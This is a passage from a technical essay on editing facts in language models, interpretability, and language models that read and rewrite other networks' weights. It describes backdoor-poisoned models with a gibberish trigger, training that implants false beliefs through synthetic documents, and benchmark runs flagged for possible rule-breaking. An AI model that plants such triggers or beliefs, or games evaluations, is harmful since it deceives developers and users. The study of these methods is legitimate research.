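ROME treats one weight matrix in such a module as a store of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying the matrix by the key gives the value, another list of numbers, which later layers use to answer questions about the subject. To change a fact, ROME replaces the matrix W with

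Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over several texts that end with the subject's name.
- v\* is the new value. ROME searches for one that makes the network give the new object without changing what kind of thing it takes the subject to be.
- v\* − Wk\* is the error, meaning the difference between the new value and the one the matrix gives now.
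- C = KKᵀ, where each column of K is a key from a sample of Wikipedia text. C records which directions other keys use most, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row. Multiplying the column Λ by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

If the other keys are spread evenly across all directions, this formula gives Widrow and Lehr's smallest step. Otherwise, ROME turns the step away from the directions where the other keys are most concentrated. In the two-weight example, the answer for (1, 0) had to fall by 1, and the smallest step also changed the answer for (0.6, 0.8) by −0.6. Suppose K contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). ROME's step is then about (−1, 0.29), which changes their answers by −0.37 and +0.29. The sum of the squared changes falls from 0.36 to 0.22, the lowest possible for a step that makes the required edit, but both answers are now slightly wrong,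 whereas the smallest step changed only the first.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. After the edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the question was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary training on the new fact lowered that figure to 10.3%. After the edit about Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

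ROME's edits work in only one direction. An edit that changes the network's answer about the Space Needle's location does not change its answer about which landmark Seattle is famous for, so changing both takes two edits. A database can answer both questions from one row.

### Protecting the answers that should stay

An editor can also rule out any change to certain answers, instead of keeping the total disturbance small. To protect the answer for (0.6, 0.8) in the two-weight example, the editor changes the weights only along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8) because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. One unit in that direction changes the answer for (1, 0) by 0.8, so lowering that answer by 1 takes −1.25 units, or the step (−1, 0.75). As the table for that example showed, this step gets both listed answers right but also changes the unlisted answer for (0, 1).

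*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. It puts the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and calculates a second matrix, P, that removes the part of any change Δ that would affect those keys. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the protected answers stay the same. The directions still available for edits are called the null space of K₀. Real keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit also treats barely used directions as free, which makes the protection approximate even for the listed facts.

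The method is much better than its predecessors at making many edits in a row. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 64.4% for ROME and 65.7% for MEMIT, an extension of ROME for editing many facts. However, the model's share of correct answers about similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The two-weight example suggests that this happens because no sample contains every fact stored in a model, and facts outside the sample are unprotected if their keys overlap with an edited fact's key.

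*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) got nearly the same scores as the original at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, Llama 3 ranked the new answer above the alternative in only 49% of cases, which is no better than chance on a test with two answers. The figure rose to 69% by 10,000 edits, and GPT-J's went from 48% back up to 98%, but nobody knows whether that recovery is real. Over the same 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. It also got worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones. The method worked well on Qwen2.5 but mostly failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers have a different design.

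These scores also come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, whereas users read what a model writes. When Suresh and Hariharan had the edited models write text, the text was incoherent even at 2,000 edits. Replacing a faulty text-generation function seemed to solve the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones. This suggests that the edits caused the incoherence, although Suresh and Hariharan couldn't rule out another fault in the published code.

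### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing where GPT-J stores a fact barely helps predict whether editing a given layer will change it. The researchers traced 652 facts and tried to edit each one at several layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where the editing methods ROME and MEMIT make their changes, but editing layers 4 to 9 still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

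A technician who finds the pharmacy's floor in a table can change it in the same place. A network edit can apparently succeed somewhere other than where the fact was found, perhaps by adding a signal strong enough to override the old answer while leaving its source in place. Such an override would help explain why an edited network can answer the direct question correctly and still get related ones wrong, though Hase and colleagues' results don't prove that this happens. Knowledge removed from the weights can also sometimes return.

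### Siblings, spouses and tall buildings

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested the consequences of changing a belief before ROME existed, using pairs of statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". A network that changes its answer on the first should also change its answer on the second, but not on whether vipers are venomous. The researchers' updates could correct errors and make beliefs more consistent, but worked much less well when applied several in a row. They also changed beliefs one at a time and graphed which others changed, which revealed many nonsensical dependencies. The water plant's program records what depends on what, while these researchers had to reconstruct the dependencies by experiment.

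In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a larger set of tests called RippleEdits. A ripple effect is a change in other beliefs that ought to follow from an edit. The table shows their six tests for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, and what a graph of facts would need to pass each one.

| Test | Right result | What a graph of facts needs |
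|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling has Prince as a sibling | A rule that siblings are mutual |
| Facts about the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings include the new sibling's | Following two links |
| Facts that lead to Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include the new one | Following two links |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | One node for both names |
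| Existing answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Nothing |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same | Nothing |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Models with edited weights still averaged only 38% to 66%. They scored at least 86.8% when the question used another name for the subject. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

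Most failures were new errors, not repeats of the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures by LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, after ROME edits, the model gave its old answer in 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. An inspector who checked only for the old answer would miss most of these failures.

Similarity between a model's internal representations probably explains some of the ripple effects of an edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations among these representations. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes another study that analysed useful ripple effects by comparing the gradients of the edited fact and related facts. Both results are consistent with the arithmetic of overlapping keys.

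Questions that combine several facts are harder still. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly before any edits. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts when asked directly, but gave the right new answer to only 7.0% of the combined questions. After ROME edits, it gave the right new answer to 7.4% of them, or 19.9% when it wrote out its steps.

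One reason that changing a fact may not change what follows from it is that a network computes its layers in a fixed order. To name the country of the world's tallest building without writing out the steps, it has to identify the Burj Khalifa in an earlier layer and find its country in a later one. If it doesn't identify the building until layer 12, it can't use a fact about the building stored in layer 5. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of editing GPT-J at different depths. With an edit at layer 5, the model answered 28.3% of two-step questions correctly when the new fact was the first step, but only 3.9% when it was the second. With an edit at layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%.

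He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers, which raised the average to 31.6%, from 16.1% for the best single layer. But the share of right answers about similar subjects fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's writing became much more repetitive. Correcting the fact again would also mean changing six copies.

The strongest models of late 2026 write out long chains of steps, and each written step gives the network another pass through all its layers, which should reduce this problem. Larger models also did better on RippleEdits, so the low scores of these small models are probably a poor guide to how an edited frontier model would do. But in *MQuAKE*, writing out the steps still left ROME's score far below the level before editing.

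### Deciding what ought to follow

All these tests require someone to know which other answers should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 reasons why model editing is harder than it looks, and most of them have little to do with neural networks.

Five problems concern what the right result of an edit would be. What a piece of evidence supports depends on background beliefs, which may differ between a model and the people judging it. A correction can also leave several possibilities open. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, for example, both could be American or both Canadian. Developers want to be able to make any edit, even one like "The moon is made of cheese", whose consequences nobody can list. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or context, and a model should perhaps resist some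 changes from people it has no reason to trust. Finally, working out the consequences of an edit takes computation that an agent might need for its task.

Three more problems concern the tests used to evaluate editing. Some questions have no agreed answer to compare a model's answer with. For example, experts may disagree about how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. Some test statements are too vague to be true or false, such as the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. And most tests replace a true belief with a false one, although editing is meant to correct false beliefs. Testing real corrections requires finding mistakes that models still make, which gets harder as models improve.

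An explicit model has nearly all of these problems too. If it is told that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, the AGM postulates do not determine which country they share, although a truth maintenance system can at least record who said they were compatriots.

The last four problems are specific to language models. A model trained on text by many people may imitate their different beliefs rather than have its own, in which case it isn't clear whose belief an edit changes. Or it may be more like a database that its developers are responsible for keeping consistent. Training on fixed text also doesn't teach a model to revise beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to do so. And a model can express 80% confidence through the probability it gives an answer or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit might change one without the other.

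Hase and colleagues then built a small artificial world in which the right answers were known exactly. They used facts from Wikidata, a public database, and specified which properties depend on which. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of statements about this world. For comparison they used an ideal Bayesian agent, a program that learns from the same statements and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. It calculates the chance of an occupation by averaging over the schools a person may have attended:

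p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school).

Suppose 80% of one school's graduates are architects and 10% of another's are. The agent thinks there is a 95% chance Ana went to the first school and a 5% chance she went to the second. The chance that she is an architect is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 76.5%. If a correction swaps the probabilities of her having attended each school, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5%.

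The language model learned the edited facts perfectly. But when the agent changed its answer to a dependent question, the model gave the agent's new answer only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit gave Grace Stone Coates a different university, the agent's best guess about her occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's did not. The model also did not accept the statement that the new fact "is true", though it gave that fact when asked.

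The model was tiny and hadn't learned basic logic, and the agent had the list of dependencies from the start. The 1% is therefore not an estimate for large models. But unclear standards are unlikely to explain this failure, since the agent's answers followed exactly from its assumptions.

### Training on documents that take the fact for granted

Some researchers now teach a model a new fact by training it on large numbers of synthetic documents. A language model writes these as news articles, textbook passages and commentary that all assume the fact is true. In the pharmacy example, one document could be a porter's complaint about carrying boxes up from the last lift stop. Like the implications that SEAL writes for itself, such documents can teach the model the fact's consequences along with the fact.

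A model that holds a new belief deeply should keep it when, for instance, it has reason to doubt the source or someone argues against it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), training on synthetic documents changed a Llama model's beliefs even though the model rated the documents on many subjects as obviously machine-written, often nearly as much so as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. After training, models also found the documents about their new belief more realistic than the original model had.

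This is a problem for tracing beliefs to their sources. A truth maintenance system withdraws a belief when someone discredits its source. The Llama model could classify a source as doubtful but still adopted its claims. Asking a model after training whether its sources look reliable is a poor check, because the training also affects how it rates them.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests how well a model's beliefs stand up to argument when they are trained into the weights and when they are supplied in the prompt. For the weights, researchers trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. For the prompt, they put the fact in a marked section and trained with 200 to 500 documents per fact to teach the model to believe what that section contained. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but when users pushed back over several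 turns, the beliefs from the prompt gave way more easily than those trained into the weights.

It isn't obvious whether it is better to correct a fact in the weights or in the prompt. A belief in the weights that survives argument is useful when the user is wrong, but not when the user has noticed a mistake the developer made. A fact in the prompt also has the advantage that anyone can read and change it.

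### Editing the weights or editing a store

Zhong and colleagues directly compared weight edits with an external store. Their system, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the new facts in a list. The model splits a question into parts and gives a tentative answer to each. A search program then finds the most similar fact in the list, and the model changes its answer if that fact contradicts it. The table gives the percentage of combined questions that each system answered correctly when the model wrote out its steps. MEND trains a second network to make weight edits.

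| System | Invented facts, one question's edits at a time | Invented facts, edits for 3,000 questions at once | Real updates, one at a time | Real updates, 1,868 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, weights edited with MEMIT | 11.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-J, weights edited with MEND | 11.7 | 6.1 | 38.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-J with MeLLo | 38.9 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-3.5 with MeLLo | 52.1 | 30.9 | 91.1 | 85.5 |

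The store was more accurate in every comparison on the same model, and it also beat ROME's 19.9% on invented facts. But its accuracy also fell as the list grew, because MeLLo has to find every relevant fact to answer a combined question. The stronger model's accuracy fell much less on real updates. These results are from 2023, and neither GPT-J nor GPT-3.5 is close to current models in ability.

RippleEdits supports the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. With LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. On logical consequences for popular subjects, it scored 57.2% compared with ROME's 22.0%. The unedited weights therefore already contained much of what the model needed to work out the consequences, and the model used this better when the new fact was in the prompt than when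 ROME had edited it into the weights.

Someone who prefers to edit weights can rightly reply that explicit systems don't work out consequences automatically either. Wikidata records a person's mother and siblings separately, so changing one does not change the other. Cohen and colleagues had to write logical rules by hand for 54 relations to determine the right answers, and Hase and colleagues had to specify the dependencies that their Bayesian agent used. If the robot relied on the hospital's plain table, it would likewise head for a room it can't reach.

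But the reply applies to only the first of the six tests for Prince, because only that one needs a logical rule. A program can pass the other five by following links in the graph, as long as Prince's two names belong to one node. GPT-2 edited with ROME scored only about 38% on each kind of two-link question, and about the same on facts that should not have changed. The comparison favors the graph, though, because Cohen and colleagues made their questions from Wikidata. Failures from a missing rule are also more predictable than those from a weight edit, because the dependent entries keep their old values. Once someone adds the rule, it works for every family in the graph.

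*ChainEdit* uses logical rules to try to update the facts that follow from an edit to a network's weights. This requires a set of rules, and each further edit to the weights could disturb something else. If the rules exist, it seems easier to apply them to a database than to edit the weights.

Nobody can write all the rules that link facts to their consequences. If a language model's prompt includes the facts that the pharmacy is now on floor 5 and that the freight lift stops only at floors 1 to 4, the model can infer that it needs another route, even if no programmer connected rooms to lifts. But a technician can't look up beforehand whether the model will make that inference.

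## Whether trained networks can be read and repaired directly

A technician who could read the robot's network directly could predict whether it will connect rooms to lifts, and could repair it if it won't. Minsky thought that nothing outside a network could access what the network had learned, and the argument for explicit models depends on a version of this claim. Researchers have since learned to read parts of trained networks. In November 2026, a group at MIT reported that a language model had repaired another by rewriting a tiny share of its weights.

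### How researchers find features and circuits

Interpretability researchers mostly look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, such as "this word names a place". A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that carries out a step, such as copying a name from earlier in a text.

Superposition, in which features overlap, makes it misleading to look for features by studying one neuron at a time. Suppose two neurons represent three features, "pharmacy", "lift" and "Monday". The network can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only "pharmacy" is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer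 correctly reads "pharmacy" as present and the others as absent. If "pharmacy" and "lift" are both active, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer reads each at half strength. The arrangement works well as long as few features are active at once.

Someone who watched only the first neuron would see it go up for "pharmacy" and down for both "lift" and "Monday". The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

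x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction and each f is its strength. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers then look at which texts activate a direction and name it. Someone still has to check that name, as Wentworth said of any learned item.

To find a circuit, researchers trace which features raise or lower others on a particular input. They then change a feature and see whether the output changes as they predicted, which is the causal test that Li and colleagues require of a world model. This process is slow. In 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that understanding the circuits its tools found took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

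### Whether single neurons have single meanings

Autoencoders would matter less if individual neurons were readable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's feed-forward modules are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's, so a description that uses neurons need not be longer than one that uses autoencoder features. They also built a method that traces circuits through the neurons.

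*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October 2026. It estimates, from preliminary checks of the open language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*). A pole is one side of a neuron's range, so high and low activations count separately. In the example above, the first neuron's positive pole has one job and its negative pole has two. Cammarata thinks most of the field's early evidence for arbitrary packing actually showed neurons extending one concept to related cases.

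A neuron that serves two functions might still cause little confusion if it rarely serves both at once, because researchers could then usually tell from the input which one it is serving.

Some people at OpenAI greeted Cammarata's post as a historic breakthrough, but interpretability researchers were generally less enthusiastic. thezvi concluded that it was an important update about how networks form, but that it didn't show interpretability would soon be solved. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* was hopeful but warned that Cammarata might be right about the finding and wrong about what it means.

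I think the 90% figure is less useful for correcting a belief than it sounds. If 90% of neurons have one meaning and a circuit uses 20 of them chosen independently, the chance that all 20 have one meaning is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. More importantly, a concept can be spread across many neurons even if each of them has only one meaning. A neuron that responds only to hospital rooms may be one of hundreds that are active when the network works out where the pharmacy is. Nor can someone learn the pharmacy's floor from that neuron's label, because the network's answer depends on how its neurons connect.

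### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to have a language model explain a network's activations in words. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes two such tools. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and natural-language autoencoders learn to explain activations without being shown correct explanations.

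With either tool, an inspector might learn that the robot's network represents "the pharmacy is on this lift's route" while the robot waits at the lift. That would help greatly in finding the error, but it wouldn't show which weights to change, or whether the network represents the same thing when someone words the request differently. The translation could also be wrong, and a fluent wrong sentence may mislead people even more than a wrong label on a graph.

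Another problem is the amount of output to inspect. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Anthropic's J-Lens tool produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model itself writes, and that sparse autoencoders find millions of features. They suggest that language models could do much of this repetitive inspection, even if they are no better at it than people.

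### A language model that edits weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Weight-space programming is their term for having a general-purpose language model read or write another network's weights directly, following a description in words instead of using gradient descent.

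In the reading experiments, Astra used the weights of small networks to identify which played Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway, which shape an image generator drew, and which language a tiny language model had learned. It couldn't tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, or too ready to agree with its user. According to Ahmed, it succeeded when it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which show how they move information between words.

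Astra also repaired a network that was failing to control a car in Kinetix, a simulated physics environment, by changing 3.5% of its weights in one reply (*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, 2026). For Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network without running any code, and the network scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of PPO, a standard method that uses gradient descent to make rewarded actions more likely. Goworek and colleagues consider that PPO result a weak baseline, because other researchers have reported about 679 for a tuned version of PPO, though possibly under different scoring.

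Astra's access to the networks varied widely between experiments. One critic, Matthew Honnibal, counted only three experiments that used raw weights alone. In every language-model experiment, Astra could use Python. The networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra. In the Hindustan Times, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said Astra had probably acquired the ability from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same kind of work.

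### The loops in Qwen

The result that drew the most attention concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. In 85 of the first 96 test answers, the model repeated the same piece of reasoning until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report.

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra practice problems, a Python environment containing the weights, and permission to run the model up to 50 times. Astra traced the repetition to the feed-forward modules in layers 15 and 19, which both added the same direction to the activations. It changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total) to weaken that direction. The session lasted about 20 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

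| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MATH-500, a set of hard mathematics problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Answers on MATH-500 that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| Correct answers on GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Score on IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |

This kind of repair replaces W, the matrix that adds the unwanted direction, with W − r(rᵀW), where r is that direction scaled to length 1. This removes the direction from everything W produces. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and W produces (1, 2) for some input. The part along r has length 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no overlap with r. Subtracting half as much would weaken the direction without removing it. Either change affects every input, whatever its subject.

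Before the edit, only about 7% of Qwen's answers on MATH-500 finished, which is close to the share it got right. Afterwards, about 67% finished and 48% were right, so the edit seems to have let the model use mathematical ability it already had. Results from Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely got stuck in loops, support this, since Astra's best edit raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian account, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

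The size of Qwen's gain also depends on the sampling settings, the rules for picking each next token from the model's probabilities. Goworek and colleagues cite Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply under different settings. Some of the looping might therefore have been fixable without changing any weights.

### What language models find in trained networks

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began repeating the experiments the day after the post appeared. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each correctly named all four games in all three runs. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they had been using the weights.

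But people can see much of the same information. Each network received a 10 × 10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If nothing ever appeared in a cell during training, training did not change the weights leading from that cell, so they stayed small. A plot of the first layer's weights therefore looks like a rough map of the board, with Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

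The team then trained networks on three games of its own choosing and asked Astra to describe each network three times:

- In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits moles that pop up in nine holes. Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time. But it described the player as stepping on the moles, when the player actually hits them by choosing an action that normally does nothing. An earlier network had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.
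- In the second game, the player is a falling asteroid that dodges bullets from a spaceship. Astra called this Frogger every time and never noticed that the ship was firing the bullets.
- In the third, the player stays on one row and uses "up" and "down" to shoot. Astra worked this out once, with 64% confidence.

Astra mostly recovered where things were but not how they changed. A world model needs both, and an error about what an action does could easily cause an accident.

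Ahmed tested whether a language model could tell from a network's weights what its outputs meant. He gave Opus 5.5 all of the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 each, with no tools and no class names. Some were trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of photographs in ten classes, usually ordered so that outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus named the dataset with 90% confidence and found real evidence of this split between vehicles and animals in the last layer.

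Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network made the same distinctions as before, and Opus found the group at its new positions. But Opus got every pair of classes it interpreted wrong, because it used the names from the usual order. For example, output 2 now meant "airplane", but Opus read it as "bird".

This experiment in effect applied McDermott's advice about names to a network. Opus could find structure in the numbers, but it filled in their meaning from a dataset it remembered. It also mistook a 99.57% accurate classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs, and it named an output "frog" when a feature favouring that output responded most to trees. When Ahmed shuffled the weights of the CIFAR-10 network, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

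Most of these were single runs of one model, and Opus could not run the networks on images, which is how a researcher would normally check a label. Models fine-tuned to read weights may also do better. Ahmed describes language models of this kind, called Weight Oracles, which simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy when ordinary code did part of the calculation.

### Finding a poisoned model but not the poison

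Reading weights would be especially useful for finding a fault that ordinary tests miss. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights. One model in each pair had learned to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra had to find the poisoned model by reading the weights as text, without running any code.

When the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs. It found that training had changed the weights for some very rare tokens in the poisoned model but not in the other. It identified these tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. When the poison was added after training, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10 runs, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about 17% of the time. In a harder test with pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's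 behavior), it picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases.

Astra never found the keyword or described what a malicious model did. Its answers might be enough for a developer to reject a model, but the developer would need to know what to change to correct it.

### Turning written weights back into code

The networks that language models write are much easier to read. Goworek and colleagues gave Opus and a fresh copy of Astra the weights of a Breakout network that Astra had written, along with the game's rules and source code, and asked each to turn the network back into code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python version in a few minutes, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

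The two models also gave matching explanations of how the network worked. One pair of units detects the ball's direction, and four others work out which column it will reach after any bounces off the walls. The second layer then steers the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks, so a person who wanted it to aim at them would know to add aiming rather than look for something to adjust. The translations also preserved mistakes. Programs recovered from three other written networks, including one that scored only 1, matched those networks in every state tested.

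Astra's network is easy to translate back into a program because it began as one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of those have values in the hundreds, so its units work like on-off switches. Training with PPO instead gives nearly every weight a small nonzero value, typically about 0.08. Older language models could already write good Python programs for these games but wrote poor networks for them, which suggests that Astra added the ability to translate programs into weights.

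It did much worse when there was no obvious program to translate. Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any examples. Its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design gets 96.7%.

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast using another measure of readability. Opus wrote transformers, the type of network used in language models, and described each one in at most 200 words. A fresh copy of Opus then rebuilt each network from its description. On 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, both the original and rebuilt networks were 100% accurate on new examples.

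The network for greatest common divisors shows why so few words are enough. It repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which keeps their common divisors the same. Starting from (12, 8), it gets (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and then (4, 0), so the answer is 4. Three ReLU units compute this step, and the network repeats it 1,000 times. No such method is known for language tasks. To judge whether a review was positive, Opus used 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that checks for a preceding "not". This worked reasonably well, but Opus's networks for recognising paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer.

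### What happens when a written network is trained

A written network might still be a good compromise if people could read it and then improve it by training. Lehmann (2026) tested this in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* with 20 unpublished families of games. Nine language models received each game's code, but not the test levels, and wrote either a Python player or a network's weights.

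With a fixed network design of 57,289 weights, the best model's networks solved 56% of the test episodes after feedback, while the four strongest models' Python programs solved 97–100%. When the models could design their own networks, those four solved 68–90%. These networks were essentially programs too, since 93% of their weights were zero and most of the others were small integers or powers of two. Ordinary numerical programs under similar limits solved 91%, compared with 79% for the networks.

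Lehmann applied PPO training to networks with written weights in the fixed design, and the first update removed most of their success. Random changes of the same size did too. Lehmann asked three language models for sturdier weights, and two wrote some that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise. But PPO's first update to these weights was 10 to 100 times larger than the noise they could tolerate, and it again removed most of the networks' success.

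One likely reason is that these designs depend on exact values. An update that makes thousands of zero weights slightly nonzero opens thousands of connections the writer meant to keep closed. The fixed design also runs one of its blocks 128 times per move, so an error that grows by 1% each time will be about 3.6 times larger by the end. A trained network is usually less brittle, probably because it developed through many small changes and had to keep working after each one.

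These results provide little evidence about whether people can read networks trained by gradient descent. Nobody has turned a large trained language model into a short program that matches it in every case. If a task has a readable program, Lehmann's results suggest using the program itself, which plays better and runs faster than the network.

### Scores on reading and repair

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, put these abilities on a common scale with 42 tasks. The score for each task is

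S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c).

G measures success at the task, which for a repair is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. D is the damage to the network's other abilities, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets that the model used. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement, lowers other abilities by 10% and uses half of each budget scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.43. The table shows the two best models tested, which did not include Astra.

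| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10 tasks) | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks (13 tasks; 9 for GPT-6.1 Sol) | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Telling impossible edits from difficult ones (5 tasks) | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks (6 tasks) | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data (8 tasks) | 0.207 | 0.220 |

An automatic check flagged some runs for possible rule-breaking. Those runs scored zero and had not yet been reviewed, so the true scores may be higher. But the order of the scores fits the other evidence. The models did well at reading small networks and writing new ones, but much worse at repairing existing ones. No repair to a language model came close to what gradient descent can achieve. On the four tasks involving reasoning loops like Qwen's, only Opus and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored above zero, Opus on three and Sonnet on one.

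In the tasks with impossible edits, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol had to judge whether a network had a skill that some fault was blocking, as Qwen did, or lacked the skill. Opus did about as well as random guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol did worse. Someone who relied on these models for a repair might therefore spend hours looking for a fault that didn't exist.

### Repairing a fault and revising a belief

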